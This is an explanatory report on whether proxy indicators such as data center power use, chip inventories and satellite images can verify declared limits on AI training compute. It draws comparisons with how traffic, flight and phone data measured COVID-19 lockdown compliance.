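# Can aggregate proxy indicators verify limits on AI training compute and deployment?

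## What would be checked, and what a proxy must do

A proxy indicator is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can observe directly. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, officials could not look into every home to see who had stayed in, but they could count cars, and a nearly empty motorway suggested that most people were obeying the order. A data center's electricity use might be a similar proxy for AI training. Suppose a company promises not to train any AI model above a certain size. Outsiders cannot watch the training, but a very large model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips running for months, and a building full of such chips draws about as much power as a town. Could measuring that power show that the company is keeping its promise?

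Both readings are aggregate. They add up many people or many machines, so the total doesn't show what any single one is doing. That is a large part of their appeal, since nobody has to admit inspectors or hand over trade secrets. Rivals have reason to want some such check. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring AI chips, points out that rival companies or countries might all prefer to proceed more carefully, or even to forgo the most dangerous kinds of model, and still have no way to verify that the others were doing the same.

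### Kinds of declared limit

A declared limit is a ceiling, pause or ban that a developer or state says it is following. The measurements an outsider would need depend heavily on which of the three it is.

A cap on the number of chips an organization holds is the simplest limit to check, at least on paper, because chips can be counted without knowing what they compute. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, TSMC alone makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so counting could start close to where they are made. Because chips are then shipped and installed in buildings with power lines, sales figures, satellite images of data centers and grid connections also provide evidence of how many an organization holds.

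A cap on the training compute of one model is harder to verify. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The total builds up over weeks or months. An outsider would need to know how many chips worked on that model, for how long, and how close to full capacity they ran, and would need to distinguish that work from everything else running in the same building.

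A limit could instead cap the share of its computing that a company spends on research, leaving the rest free for customers. Checking this limit requires knowing how the computing is split between research (training and experiments) and inference (running a finished model to answer users). Total computing doesn't show that split, and both uses can run on the same chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the split among the things that could be verified today or soon, but the methods it has in mind are audits, tamper-resistant records, mechanisms built into the hardware and protection for whistleblowers, which all need someone or something inside the company.

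A pause is most like a lockdown, because the activity should stop on a known date and an outsider can look for a fall from the baseline, the normal level before that date. But a company that pauses training has a strong commercial reason to let its customers use the idle chips. If it does, electricity use stays the same even though the pause is real.

The last type of limit is a deployment restriction, which is a rule on where, to whom or whether a developer may make a model available. Chips and power matter much less here. Answering one request takes far less computation than a training run, and Shavit warns that people can copy a trained model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model) undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards. Widely used systems can use more compute in total to answer requests than they used in training, up to several orders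 of magnitude more according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal. But electricity readings can't identify which model is answering or who is asking. Web traffic looks more promising for that.

Indicators of this sort cannot verify some rules. For example, a government might forbid training on data about cyberattacks while allowing runs of any size on other material. Shavit observes that even an outsider who knows exactly where the facility is cannot readily tell a socially useful training run from one meant for crime. The hardware is the same, and at most the code and data differ.

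### From chips to FLOP to kilowatts

Training compute follows from four quantities:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP per second) × utilization × time (seconds)

Peak speed is a chip's maximum speed as stated by its manufacturer. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier step. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, gives typical values. The Nvidia H100, now the usual reference chip, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Language-model training usually reaches 20% to 60% utilization, and the largest runs last two to four months.

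Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, and Erben and colleagues put its training compute at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilization, the formula gives a training time of about 70 days, well within the usual range. A run of 10^26 FLOP at the same utilization would need about 32,000 H100s to finish in 90 days.

A rule of thumb for converting chips to electricity is 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent for the whole facility. An H100-equivalent expresses other AI chips as the number of H100s that would do the same work. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, and the servers, network and cooling use the rest. A site full of actual H100s tends to draw rather more than this, and a site with newer chips less, because newer chips do more operations per watt. By this rule, the 10^26 run draws about 32 megawatts for three months, or roughly 70 gigawatt-hours.

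An outsider has to work backwards from energy use to compute, which gives only a rough estimate. Even if the 70 gigawatt-hours are known exactly and all went into one training run, utilization anywhere from 20% to 60% means the run could have taken between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The range is wider if the number format is also unknown. Erben and colleagues note that 8-bit arithmetic typically doubles a chip's speed compared with 16-bit, so the top of the range rises to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips draw much the same power either way. The highest estimate is then six times the lowest, and not knowing what else the energy was used for would add more uncertainty.

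Large sites make the problem worse. xAI's cluster in Memphis was the first to reach 100,000 H100s, in July 2024. At 40% utilization, a cluster of that size performs 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about a month. Knowing that such a site exists and is running is therefore very weak evidence of whether its owner has crossed a threshold.

### What current law does with these numbers

The compute thresholds in the two best-known AI laws trigger duties but don't limit how much compute a developer may use to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities matching the most advanced models and so may pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on such models, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks at the latest, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and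 protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model lacks these capabilities, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, works in much the same way, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Most of the law's obligations apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

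*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold this way, as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. A filter can still be useful when it is somewhat out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. An old, low threshold is a bigger problem for outside checking, because smaller runs are harder to distinguish from a large site's ordinary workload.

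The developer works out the number. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for model providers, a provider may use any estimation method if, in its own best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30%. It can use the formula above or count operations from the model's design. For a standard large language model, the second method only requires multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model learns from).

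The guidelines also specify which computation counts. A provider must include the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples it discarded. It may leave out exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, safety evaluations, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs were used to train the new one. All of that omitted work can run on the same chips and add to the same site's electricity use. An outsider who estimated training compute from that electricity use would then get a higher figure than an honest developer had declared, perhaps much higher, and the gap would not be evidence of cheating.

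For checking a declared figure, the EU guidelines cite general powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines, which took effect on 2 August 2026. They don't give a method, but Erben and colleagues suggest some in a study that does not represent the Commission's position. Their first suggestion is to compare estimates. A regulator would ask for both the hardware count and the design count, and could add its own estimate from the energy used in training. A difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of non-compliance, but a factor of two can arise innocently. They acknowledge that this check is vulnerable to fraud, because the provider supplies all the inputs and will pass if it falsifies them consistently.

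Records from cloud companies would help, since these companies already log their customers' usage for billing. But the records give only an upper bound on the size of a training run, about three quarters of data centers are outside Europe, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud supplier. For runs that nobody declares, Erben and colleagues suggest a map of large computing clusters that regulators could build from public announcements, reporting rules and, if necessary, satellite images and energy tracking. They worry that this last group of methods is intrusive and would keep it for high-risk actors suspected of persistent false reporting. Outside indicators are therefore a last resort in the one detailed treatment of the European case.

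The Commission's later actions point the same way. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, described an internal document that gave lower priority to the method for estimating models' energy consumption, which is a problem for any cross-check that starts from energy. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, gives evaluators potentially deep access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model. Its article on access is about testing what a model can do, and mentions neither chip counts nor power records. The EU's AI Office is seeking evidence from documents and insiders. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and it has opened a channel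 for whistleblowers.

California has even less outside verification. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in response to objections (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting of this kind does not replace outside verification.

### Three tests for an indicator

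Whether a proxy could fill that gap depends on how closely it follows the thing it stands for. A little notation helps. Write the reading as

R = a × X + B

where X is the restricted activity, a is how much the reading rises for each unit of it, and B is everything else that feeds into the reading. Three requirements follow.

- **Response.** The reading must move when the restricted activity moves, which means that a has to be large enough to notice.
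- **Specificity.** The reading must not move much for other reasons. B can be big, but its swings have to be small next to the change in X that the checker hopes to catch.
- **Stability.** The relation must hold over time. If a drifts, last year's conversion from reading to activity gives the wrong answer this year.

In the motorway example, *X* is the number of trips the order forbids. Freight lorries and essential workers belong to *B*, and cause little error as long as their numbers are steady. If people gave up trains for cars out of fear of infection, *a* would change, because the same number of outings would put more vehicles on the road.

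As a check on a cap for one training run, electricity use does well on response, because training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes a great deal of power. It does poorly on specificity, because B includes customers' requests and uncounted research, and both can vary widely. Its stability is also doubtful, because new chips, 8-bit arithmetic and better software each change the number of operations per kilowatt-hour. More radical changes are possible. Erben and colleagues cite BitNet, an experimental design that replaced most multiplications with additions and cut the energy of those operations by a factor of 9 to 39.

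Whether a meter is adequate depends on the limit being checked. For a cap on chips held, it hardly matters whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, so most of what was in B moves into X and the specificity problem shrinks. The same meter fails outright for a cap on the research share, which depends on what the chips are computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that even tamper-proof meters attached to individual chips cannot show this.

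### Millions of drivers, a handful of firms

Movement data had a further advantage that AI indicators lack. A lockdown covers millions of people, and a health ministry wants to know roughly how much less they are mixing on average. One resident who drives to the beach every day barely changes the traffic count or the epidemic. Random variation also mostly cancels out. If people vary independently, the error in their average shrinks with the square root of their number. With ten million people, the error is 0.03% of the typical variation between individuals, while with five companies it is about 45% of the typical variation between companies.

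Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is much closer to the second case, because few organizations have the chips for it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts this in favor of verification, since fewer parties have to agree, and Erben and colleagues think it makes large clusters easier to find. Both points are probably right, but with so few organizations, one organization's deviation doesn't average out. Suppose five companies of equal size agree to cap their training runs, and one breaks the cap and uses 30% more electricity as a result. The total for the five rises by 6%. If their lawful business with customers were doubling every year, the total would rise by about that much in a month anyway. And unlike the trip to the beach, that single violation could matter, because it may be what the agreement was meant to prevent.

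The natural remedy is to monitor each company's sites separately instead of adding their readings together, which is feasible with so few of them. Verification would then depend on individual readings, whose errors no longer cancel out, and the companies would know which readings count. Drivers in 2020 generally did not plan their trips around the traffic counter, but Shavit assumes that a developer may gain from breaking the rule and will try it only if it can still appear compliant.

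## Pandemic studies: what traffic, flights and phone data showed about compliance

Lockdowns were an easier case for proxy indicators than AI limits would be, and researchers had plenty of data. By mid-April 2020, both Google and Apple were publishing figures on how much people moved. Such figures showed quickly and clearly that movement had fallen, but they were much weaker evidence of whether people were obeying the rules.

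### What each indicator counted

Google began publishing its Community Mobility Reports on April 2, 2020. The data came from people who had turned on Location History, a Google account setting that is off by default. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google processed the data. For each day and area, Google counted how many of these users visited shops and restaurants, groceries and pharmacies, parks, and transit stations. It also counted how many spent more than an hour at work, and estimated the average time people spent at home. It published each number as a percentage change from a baseline, the median for the same day of the week between January 3 and February 6, 2020.

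This baseline is easy to misread because each category has seven baseline values, one for each day of the week. If a park normally gets 1,000 visitors on a Wednesday and 2,000 on a Saturday, then 1,000 visitors count as no change on the Wednesday but as a 50% fall on the Saturday. Google therefore advised health officials not to compare weekdays with weekends. It also pointed out that the baseline isn't adjusted for the seasons, and visits to parks tend to rise in spring with or without a lockdown. Google used an example from March to show that a public holiday, when workplaces empty for a day, can look much like a response to the virus.

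Google's *Mobility Report CSV Documentation* recommended against comparing countries, or cities with rural areas, because the accuracy of phone locations and Google's knowledge of local shops and parks vary from place to place. Google also changed its method during 2020, and one change may have shifted some regions' figures up or down from mid-April, during the first lockdowns. It warned that the same value in April 2020 and months later might not indicate the same "behavior or adherence", since people move away and Google updates its maps.

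Google added random noise to its counts before publishing them, using a technique called differential privacy that limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. For a single national count, adding or removing one person could change the probability of any given result by at most about 12%. The noise typically amounted to about 13 users for a country or state, which is negligible in a country with millions of users. For a county it was about 6 users, or 6% of the count in a county with 100. Google withheld any area with fewer than 100 users. For most categories, it also withheld any figure that had at least a 5% chance of being off by more than 10 percentage points because of the noise.

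A check on AI companies could not use this technique, because noise large enough to hide one company's business would also hide its violation.

Apple's simpler index (Apple, 2020) counted requests for directions in Apple Maps in 63 countries or regions and split them into driving, walking and public transit. *Apple's COVID Mobility Data* (Healy, 2020) explains that the index equals 100 on January 13, 2020, so every later day was compared with a single Monday in January, regardless of weekday or season. Requests for directions are also an imperfect measure of trips, because commuters who know the way don't make them and people who look up a route may then stay at home.

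Phone operators had a third kind of data, call records, which log the cell tower that handled each call or text. These records generally represent the population better than smartphone GPS data, because more people own an ordinary phone, but they locate each person less precisely (Kishore, Kiang and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring mobility to monitor travel and physical distancing interventions*). They also depend on how often people call or text. Harrison, Lefebvre and colleagues, in *Monitoring the impact of the 2020-2021 COVID-19 mobility restrictions*, found that mobility indicators in Namibia fell after phone tariffs changed, mainly because people used their phones less.

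The other indicators don't rely on phones. Road sensors count passing vehicles, and flight-tracking services log aircraft from the position signals they broadcast. The US Transportation Security Administration counts everyone it screens at airport checkpoints. These are closer to full counts than to samples, so unrepresentative data is less of a concern, but each covers only one way of traveling.

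### How well the indicators agreed

Kreslake, Aarvig and colleagues (2023), in *Checkpoint Travel Numbers as a Proxy Variable in Population-Based Studies*, tested the US checkpoint counts against two other measures. One was a continuous online survey of 45,080 Americans aged 15 to 24, with about 280 respondents each week. It asked how often they had practiced social distancing in the past week. From January 2019 to May 2022, the number of air travelers and the share of respondents who were not distancing had a rank correlation of 0.90. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the weeks ranked in the same order on both measures, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated.

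The correlation rests partly on assumed data, because the survey had no question about distancing until March 25, 2020. The researchers assumed that nobody was distancing before March 9 and filled in the next two weeks from the first real answers. Starting the comparison in March 2020 lowers the correlation only slightly, to 0.87, so the assumption doesn't explain most of it. The bigger problem is that both series mostly follow one long movement, a collapse in spring 2020 and a recovery over the next two years. When Kreslake and colleagues compared week-to-week changes, they found no significant relation for the sample as a whole.

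The survey probably explains part of this failure. With 280 respondents, the share not distancing has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points, so the difference between two weeks has an error of about 4 points. The share rose from 18% in April 2020 to 71% in May 2022, an average of about half a point a week. A survey this small could not have detected ordinary weekly changes, even if the checkpoint counts had tracked them perfectly.

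The other measure, Google's data, didn't have that weakness, and with it the weekly changes did show moderate correlations for transit stations, shops, groceries and parks. Over the whole period, air travel closely followed visits to transit stations (0.92) and to shops and restaurants (0.89), but barely followed visits to workplaces (0.24). Kreslake and colleagues think the likely reason is that many employers had adopted remote work. Anyone who used air travel to estimate office attendance would have wrongly concluded that workers had returned.

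Phone data matched road counters less well. In *What are different measures of mobility changes telling us about emission reductions*, Gensheimer, Turner and colleagues (2021) compared mobility datasets with local governments' traffic data in seven urban and rural regions. They found differences of more than 60% and no general formula for converting one measure into the other in every region. They wanted to estimate exhaust emissions, which depend on how much traffic falls, not only on whether it falls. Official counts showed that traffic emissions were 7% to 22% lower in 2020 than in 2019, and errors of 60% can easily hide a change of that size. Converting a data center's electricity use into FLOP is the same kind of task, and a conversion that works at one site may well fail at another.

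Agreement was better between Google's data and a large daily survey of Facebook users. *Social Compliance with NPIs, Mobility Patterns, and Reproduction Number* (Baccega, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 13 European countries and found average correlations between 0.70 for grocery trips and 0.95 for recreation. The comparison had to end in May 2021 because the survey's wording changed. The new question about going to work, for example, added school and the word "indoors", and the answers shifted.

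Phone data also miss some people and places. Noi, Rudolph and Dodge (2021), in *Assessing COVID-induced changes in spatiotemporal structure of mobility in the United States*, audited 26 US mobility indices from nine sources. Four of the sources disclosed how many users they had in each county. These numbers correlated with the census at 0.90 to 0.97, although they under-represented big urban areas such as Los Angeles, Houston and Chicago. Gaps in the data were a bigger problem. Google had complete figures for only 35% of county-days in 2020 and Apple for 43%, while four other providers had more than 90%. Google's gaps were probably not random, because it withheld figures where it had few users, which would mostly affect small rural counties.

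A sample can match the census county by county and still have the wrong mix of people within each county. In an analysis cited in *Characterizing US Spatial Connectivity and Implications for Geographical Disease Dynamics*, SafeGraph, a company that sells phone location data, found that its records of visits to particular places under-represented older and non-White people. In poorer countries, young children and elderly people often don't use a phone and the poorest may not own one, according to *Data considerations*, a guide from Flowminder, a nonprofit that analyzes call records. Kishore and colleagues wanted data providers to publish summary measures of how well their users represent the population, but found that providers almost never did.

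### From less movement to obedience

Lockdowns allowed some movement, so even perfect movement data would not have measured compliance. Nurses and police officers went to work, drivers delivered food, and people traveled home or looked after relatives. Flowminder listed exemptions like these and concluded that call records cannot show how many people complied, because the records don't reveal how many trips were exempt.

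Suppose trips in a city fall to 40% of normal. If exempt trips make up 40% of normal traffic, everyone may be obeying, but if they make up only 20%, at least half of the remaining trips are illegal. The phone data are identical in both cases, and a larger sample or more accurate phones would not help tell them apart. Exempt trips are part of B in the notation used earlier, and nobody had measured B. Exempt work in a data center poses the same problem for a cap on training compute.

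Choosing an indicator closer to the rule can reduce the problem. In *Household visitation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ross, Breckenridge and colleagues (2021) did this for England, where the rules restricted visits to other people's homes for much of 2020 and early 2021. They used GPS data from consenting phone users to estimate how often people made such visits. Visits averaged 39% below the pre-pandemic level in the first national lockdown, in spring 2020, 15% below it in the second, in November 2020, and 26% below it in the first weeks of the third, from January to mid-February 2021. Ross and colleagues read the weaker response in the later lockdowns as a sign that adherence was falling and that "lockdown fatigue" was real.

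They may be right, but exemptions affect this indicator too. From June 2020 the law allowed some households to pair up in "support bubbles" and visit each other, and in the GPS data a visit within a bubble looks the same as an illegal one. The rules on household visits were also stricter in some lockdowns than in others. So some visits that were legal in the later lockdowns would have been illegal in the first, and the data can't show how many.

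The rise in early 2021 is harder to attribute to legal visits. Between mid-February and early March, visits climbed back to about their pre-pandemic level, while the rules on indoor mixing stayed strict until May 17. Bubbles had existed for months by then, so they probably didn't cause the sudden jump. Ross and colleagues connect it to the vaccine rollout, which had just reached the most vulnerable groups. A large change in a proxy can suggest widespread violation when the rules and exemptions stay the same, but it can't show which visits were illegal.

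Surveys did not settle how well people complied. Ross and colleagues cite survey data in which over 90% of British people followed distancing rules most of the time, and another survey in which 92.8% of Londoners did not follow all of them. These findings can both be true because they use different standards of compliance. The parties to an AI agreement would have to choose a standard before anyone could say whether a developer had complied.

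### Legal orders and voluntary caution

Traffic, flight and phone data can understate compliance because some trips are legally exempt. They can also overstate it, because people who are afraid of infection may stay at home without any order.

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tried to separate the two. They used phone data on customer visits to 2.25 million US businesses between March and mid-May 2020, and compared businesses that were close together but under different rules. One example is the Quad Cities, an urban area on the Illinois-Iowa border. Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, in Iowa, never did. People on both sides faced similar risks and probably heard much the same local news, so a difference in visits should mostly reflect the order.

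In simplified form, their model is

log(visits) = β × order + business effect + area-week effect + error

Here "order" is 1 when the county has a stay-at-home order and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect they wanted to estimate. The business effect accounts for some shops always being busier than others. The area-week effect accounts for anything that changes across a whole commuting area in a given week, such as alarming news. They also controlled for the number of COVID-19 deaths in each county.

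In a simple version of the model without the area-week effect, a stay-at-home order seems to cut visits by about half. Adding that effect and deaths to the model lowers the estimate to a little over 7%. Total visits fell by about 60 percentage points, and Goolsbee and Syverson attribute only about 7 of those points to legal orders.

Other results are consistent with this. The estimate was almost the same whether one side of a border never had an order or got one later than the other side. Visits fell by about 8% when governments imposed orders and rose by about 5% when they lifted them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Visits also started falling before most orders took effect, fell more in counties with more deaths, and fell more at busy stores than at quiet ones in the same industry, as one would expect if people were avoiding crowds. *Japan’s voluntary lockdown* lists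 other US studies with similar findings, including one that found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed their schools and states that had not.

The border comparison could underestimate the effect of the orders. If the Illinois order also alarmed people in Iowa, visits would have fallen on both sides, and the comparison would miss that part of the effect. Goolsbee and Syverson checked whether customers were crossing borders to shop and found no sign of it, but that check would not detect alarm spreading between states. Still, the true effect would have to be several times larger than the estimated 7 points to account for most of the fall in visits.

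The seven-point figure estimates how much the orders reduced visits. It doesn't measure compliance, which may have been nearly complete in Moline. But visits fell almost as much in Davenport, which had no order, so a monitor could not have treated the fall in visits as proof of compliance.

AI developers could likewise cut back on training for reasons unrelated to a promise, such as a shortage of chips or a fall in investment. If power use at their sites dropped after a declared pause began, an outsider would want to compare them with similar companies that had not declared one. With only a handful of frontier developers, there may be no such company.

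Researchers still sometimes read compliance straight off movement data. Baccega and colleagues did so in 2025, with a measure they linked to "social compliance":

(1 − strictness of restrictions) / average movement

Strictness runs from 0 to 1. Finland, Norway, Sweden and Belgium scored high, and the researchers concluded that people there were more willing to follow the rules. But a country with few rules and little movement gets a high score regardless of how well its people obey, so the measure largely reflects people staying at home without an order. The researchers acknowledge that fear of infection could also produce high scores.

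### Flights and border rules

Airlines decide how many flights to run, so flight counts don't directly measure how many people chose to travel. In spring 2020, passenger numbers fell much further than flights. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Aviation After a Year of Pandemic* (2022), one speaker reported that the number of flights in North America fell by about 70% between January and April 2020. Another reported that passenger numbers in April 2020 were below 5% of their level a year earlier. The US checkpoint counts are consistent with the passenger figure. In the lowest week, in April 2020, 668,719 people passed through, about 4% of the number in a busy week two years later.

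If flights were at about 30% of normal and passengers at about 5%, the average plane carried roughly a sixth of its usual load. Anyone who estimated passenger travel from the number of flights would have badly underestimated the drop.

Airlines had several reasons to fly with few passengers. One was to keep their airport slots, which are permissions to take off or land at a busy airport at a set time. European rules normally require an airline to use at least 80% of its slots or risk losing them the next season. Until the European Union suspended this requirement in March 2020, the flight count included some flights that airlines operated to keep their slots rather than to meet demand for travel.

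Cargo also made flight counts a less reliable measure of passenger travel. According to the National Academies' record, air cargo fell by about a quarter at first but was back to its earlier level by late 2020, and its share of airline revenue rose from about 12% in 2019 to about 30% in 2020. On a flight tracker, a passenger jet carrying cargo and few passengers looks the same as a full one. Governments also arranged flights to bring their citizens home. In a simple count, those flights could look like breaches of a border closure, even where the closure allowed them.

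Flight data might seem better suited to checking what states themselves did at their borders. The relevant treaty, the International Health Regulations, binds the members of the World Health Organization (WHO). According to *Legal compliance is not enough*, by Worsnop, Kamradt-Scott and colleagues, the WHO declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020, and recommended against any restriction on travel or trade. All 194 member states then adopted some form of restriction.

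These 194 cases are not necessarily violations, because Article 43 of the regulations lets a state go further than the WHO recommends. The measure must not restrict traffic more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health to the appropriate level, and the state must base its decision on scientific principles, evidence and WHO guidance. If the measure refuses or delays entry or departure for more than 24 hours, the state must send its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours. The state must also review the measure within three months.

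Flight data could show the day traffic between two countries stopped. With records for each route, they might reveal a selective ban, such as the US decision in March 2020 to suspend travel from Europe's Schengen area but not, at first, from the United Kingdom. They would not show whether a government had stopped the flights or airlines had canceled them for lack of customers. They also don't include the alternatives a government considered or the reasons it sent to the WHO, and the legality of a restriction depends on those. A count of aircraft could also easily miss restrictions based on nationality, such as Paraguay's suspension of visas for Chinese citizens in early February 2020.

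Most countries sent the WHO their reasons, at least for their early measures, and Worsnop and colleagues think a majority may well have complied with the letter of the law while international travel was severely disrupted. They prefer to judge states by the treaty's purpose, which is to protect health with as little interference in travel and trade as possible. Flight data would be more useful for that, because they measure part of the interference. Someone would still have to decide how much of it was necessary, and Worsnop and colleagues say there is only weak evidence about which border measures work. An AI treaty with exceptions for safety research or national defense would have the same problem. Outside indicators might show how much computing a state was doing, but they could hardly show whether an exception applied.

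### Movement and infection

Another pandemic finding concerns how movement related to infections, rather than whether people complied with restrictions. Governments restricted movement because it spread the virus, and in spring 2020 the two were closely linked. Baccega and colleagues summarize a study by Badr and colleagues of the 25 worst-hit US counties between January and April 2020. In 20 of them, movement and the growth in cases had a correlation above 0.7, and the effect on cases appeared 9 to 12 days later.

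Nouvellet and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission*, studied 52 countries and found that in 73% of them, transmission fell significantly with the first drop in movement. In 80% of the countries, they found signs that the link between movement and transmission weakened after governments relaxed strict controls. Where the relationship changed, movement explained a median of 74% of the variation in transmission before the relaxation and 30% after it.

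Other studies found a similar pattern. *Correlations of mobility and Covid-19 transmission in global data* (Bergman and Fishman, 2023) covered 99 countries from March to December 2020. On average, a 10-point fall in movement went with a fall of 0.05 to 0.07 in the number of people each infected person infects. The link was strong in most regions in spring but weaker by summer, especially in Europe and Asia. *Mobility restrictions were associated with reductions in COVID-19 incidence*, a study of 34 mostly wealthy countries plus Singapore and Taiwan, found that less movement went with fewer cases in two-thirds of them, especially early in the pandemic. *Analyzing the demographic, spatial, and temporal factors influencing social contact patterns* warns that transmission models based only on movement data are likely to perform poorly.

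Baccega and colleagues studied 13 countries from April 2020 to March 2022. Looser restrictions correlated with more movement outside the home, with coefficients from 0.52 for workplaces and groceries to 0.69 for recreation. These kinds of movement correlated less strongly with infection, at 0.28 to 0.39. Some of that gap arises because the study compared movement and infection on the same day, even though infections take time to appear.

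Masks are one plausible reason for the weakening, since Bergman and Fishman found a weaker link where governments required face coverings. The kind of contact also matters. *The use of mobile phone data to inform analysis of COVID-19 pandemic* notes that call records can't distinguish high-risk from low-risk contact, so a walk in the park and an evening in a crowded bar can both count as one trip.

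A change in the relation between movement and infection does not show whether people obeyed the rules. Masks could change that relation even if everyone complied, and it could stay the same while many people broke the rules. In AI, the relation between training compute and a model's capabilities could change in a similar way. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, a compute limit would protect people less, but checking compliance with it would not necessarily be harder.

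### Where the indicators worked

The indicators were very good at detecting large changes that happened everywhere at once. Flowminder's analysts worked with phone operators in Curaçao, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana, Haiti, Namibia, Papua New Guinea and Sierra Leone. Harrison and colleagues report that movement fell sharply in all seven as soon as restrictions began. In Haiti the fall was about as large as the usual Sunday drop, but it stood out because it began on a known date and lasted more than a day.

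They were also fast and cheap. Google published its figures for free within two or three days, and the Transportation Security Administration posted its checkpoint counts online. Phone companies already held the underlying records for billing or for their maps, so nobody had to install a sensor or send an inspector. Noi and colleagues list seven US data sources that researchers could use for free.

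The size of the change made up for many of the faults in the data. A possible error of 10 percentage points matters little when visits to businesses have fallen by 60%. Similarly, Harrison and colleagues found that phone use was a more serious source of error in tracking routine movement than in tracking a shock as large as a lockdown.

The data also showed behavior that the restrictions were not meant to cause. In Haiti and Ghana, people left cities for rural areas, particularly between the announcement of restrictions and their start. In England, visits to other people's homes jumped after the government announced the second lockdown but before it began. The announcement of an AI pause could similarly lead developers to rush to finish training runs before the deadline. A monitor who used the weeks just before the pause as the baseline would then overestimate how far activity had fallen.

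## Outside inventories: counting data centers and chips

AI chips sit inside private buildings, so outsiders have to estimate how many there are from things they can observe, such as cooling equipment, building permits and chip companies' revenue. Road sensors and airport checkpoints, by contrast, counted almost everything that passed them. Estimates of chip numbers are more useful for checking a cap on chips held than for checking a pause or a cap on the compute used in one training run.

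### From a satellite image to a chip count

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes an inventory of large data centers called *AI data centers*. It covers 99 sites, mostly in the United States, with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The inventory's *Methodology* explains how Epoch AI's analysts arrive at these figures.

The analysts first have to find the site. Most leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Sometimes a lead gives only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, found large buildings, and matched them to a known Amazon site in Indiana.

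They then check that the building is a data center and not a warehouse or factory. Three features together are usually enough to identify a data center: rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the walls, and an electrical substation nearby. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

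The cooling equipment gives an estimate of power, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the building has to get rid of. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

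total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power used by the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to its IT power. Unless they have better evidence, the analysts assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

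One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts using standard conversions. Cooling capacity is between IT power and total facility power, so with a PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power should be between 175 and 211 megawatts.

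The last step is to convert megawatts to chips. Sometimes a company discloses which chips it installed. Otherwise, the analysts assume that a building holds the chips its owner was buying about three months before the building opened. They divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. Suppose a chip runs twice as fast as an H100 and uses 1,000 watts, or 1,740 watts with its share of the servers and network. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold about 57,000 of these chips, or 115,000 H100-equivalents.

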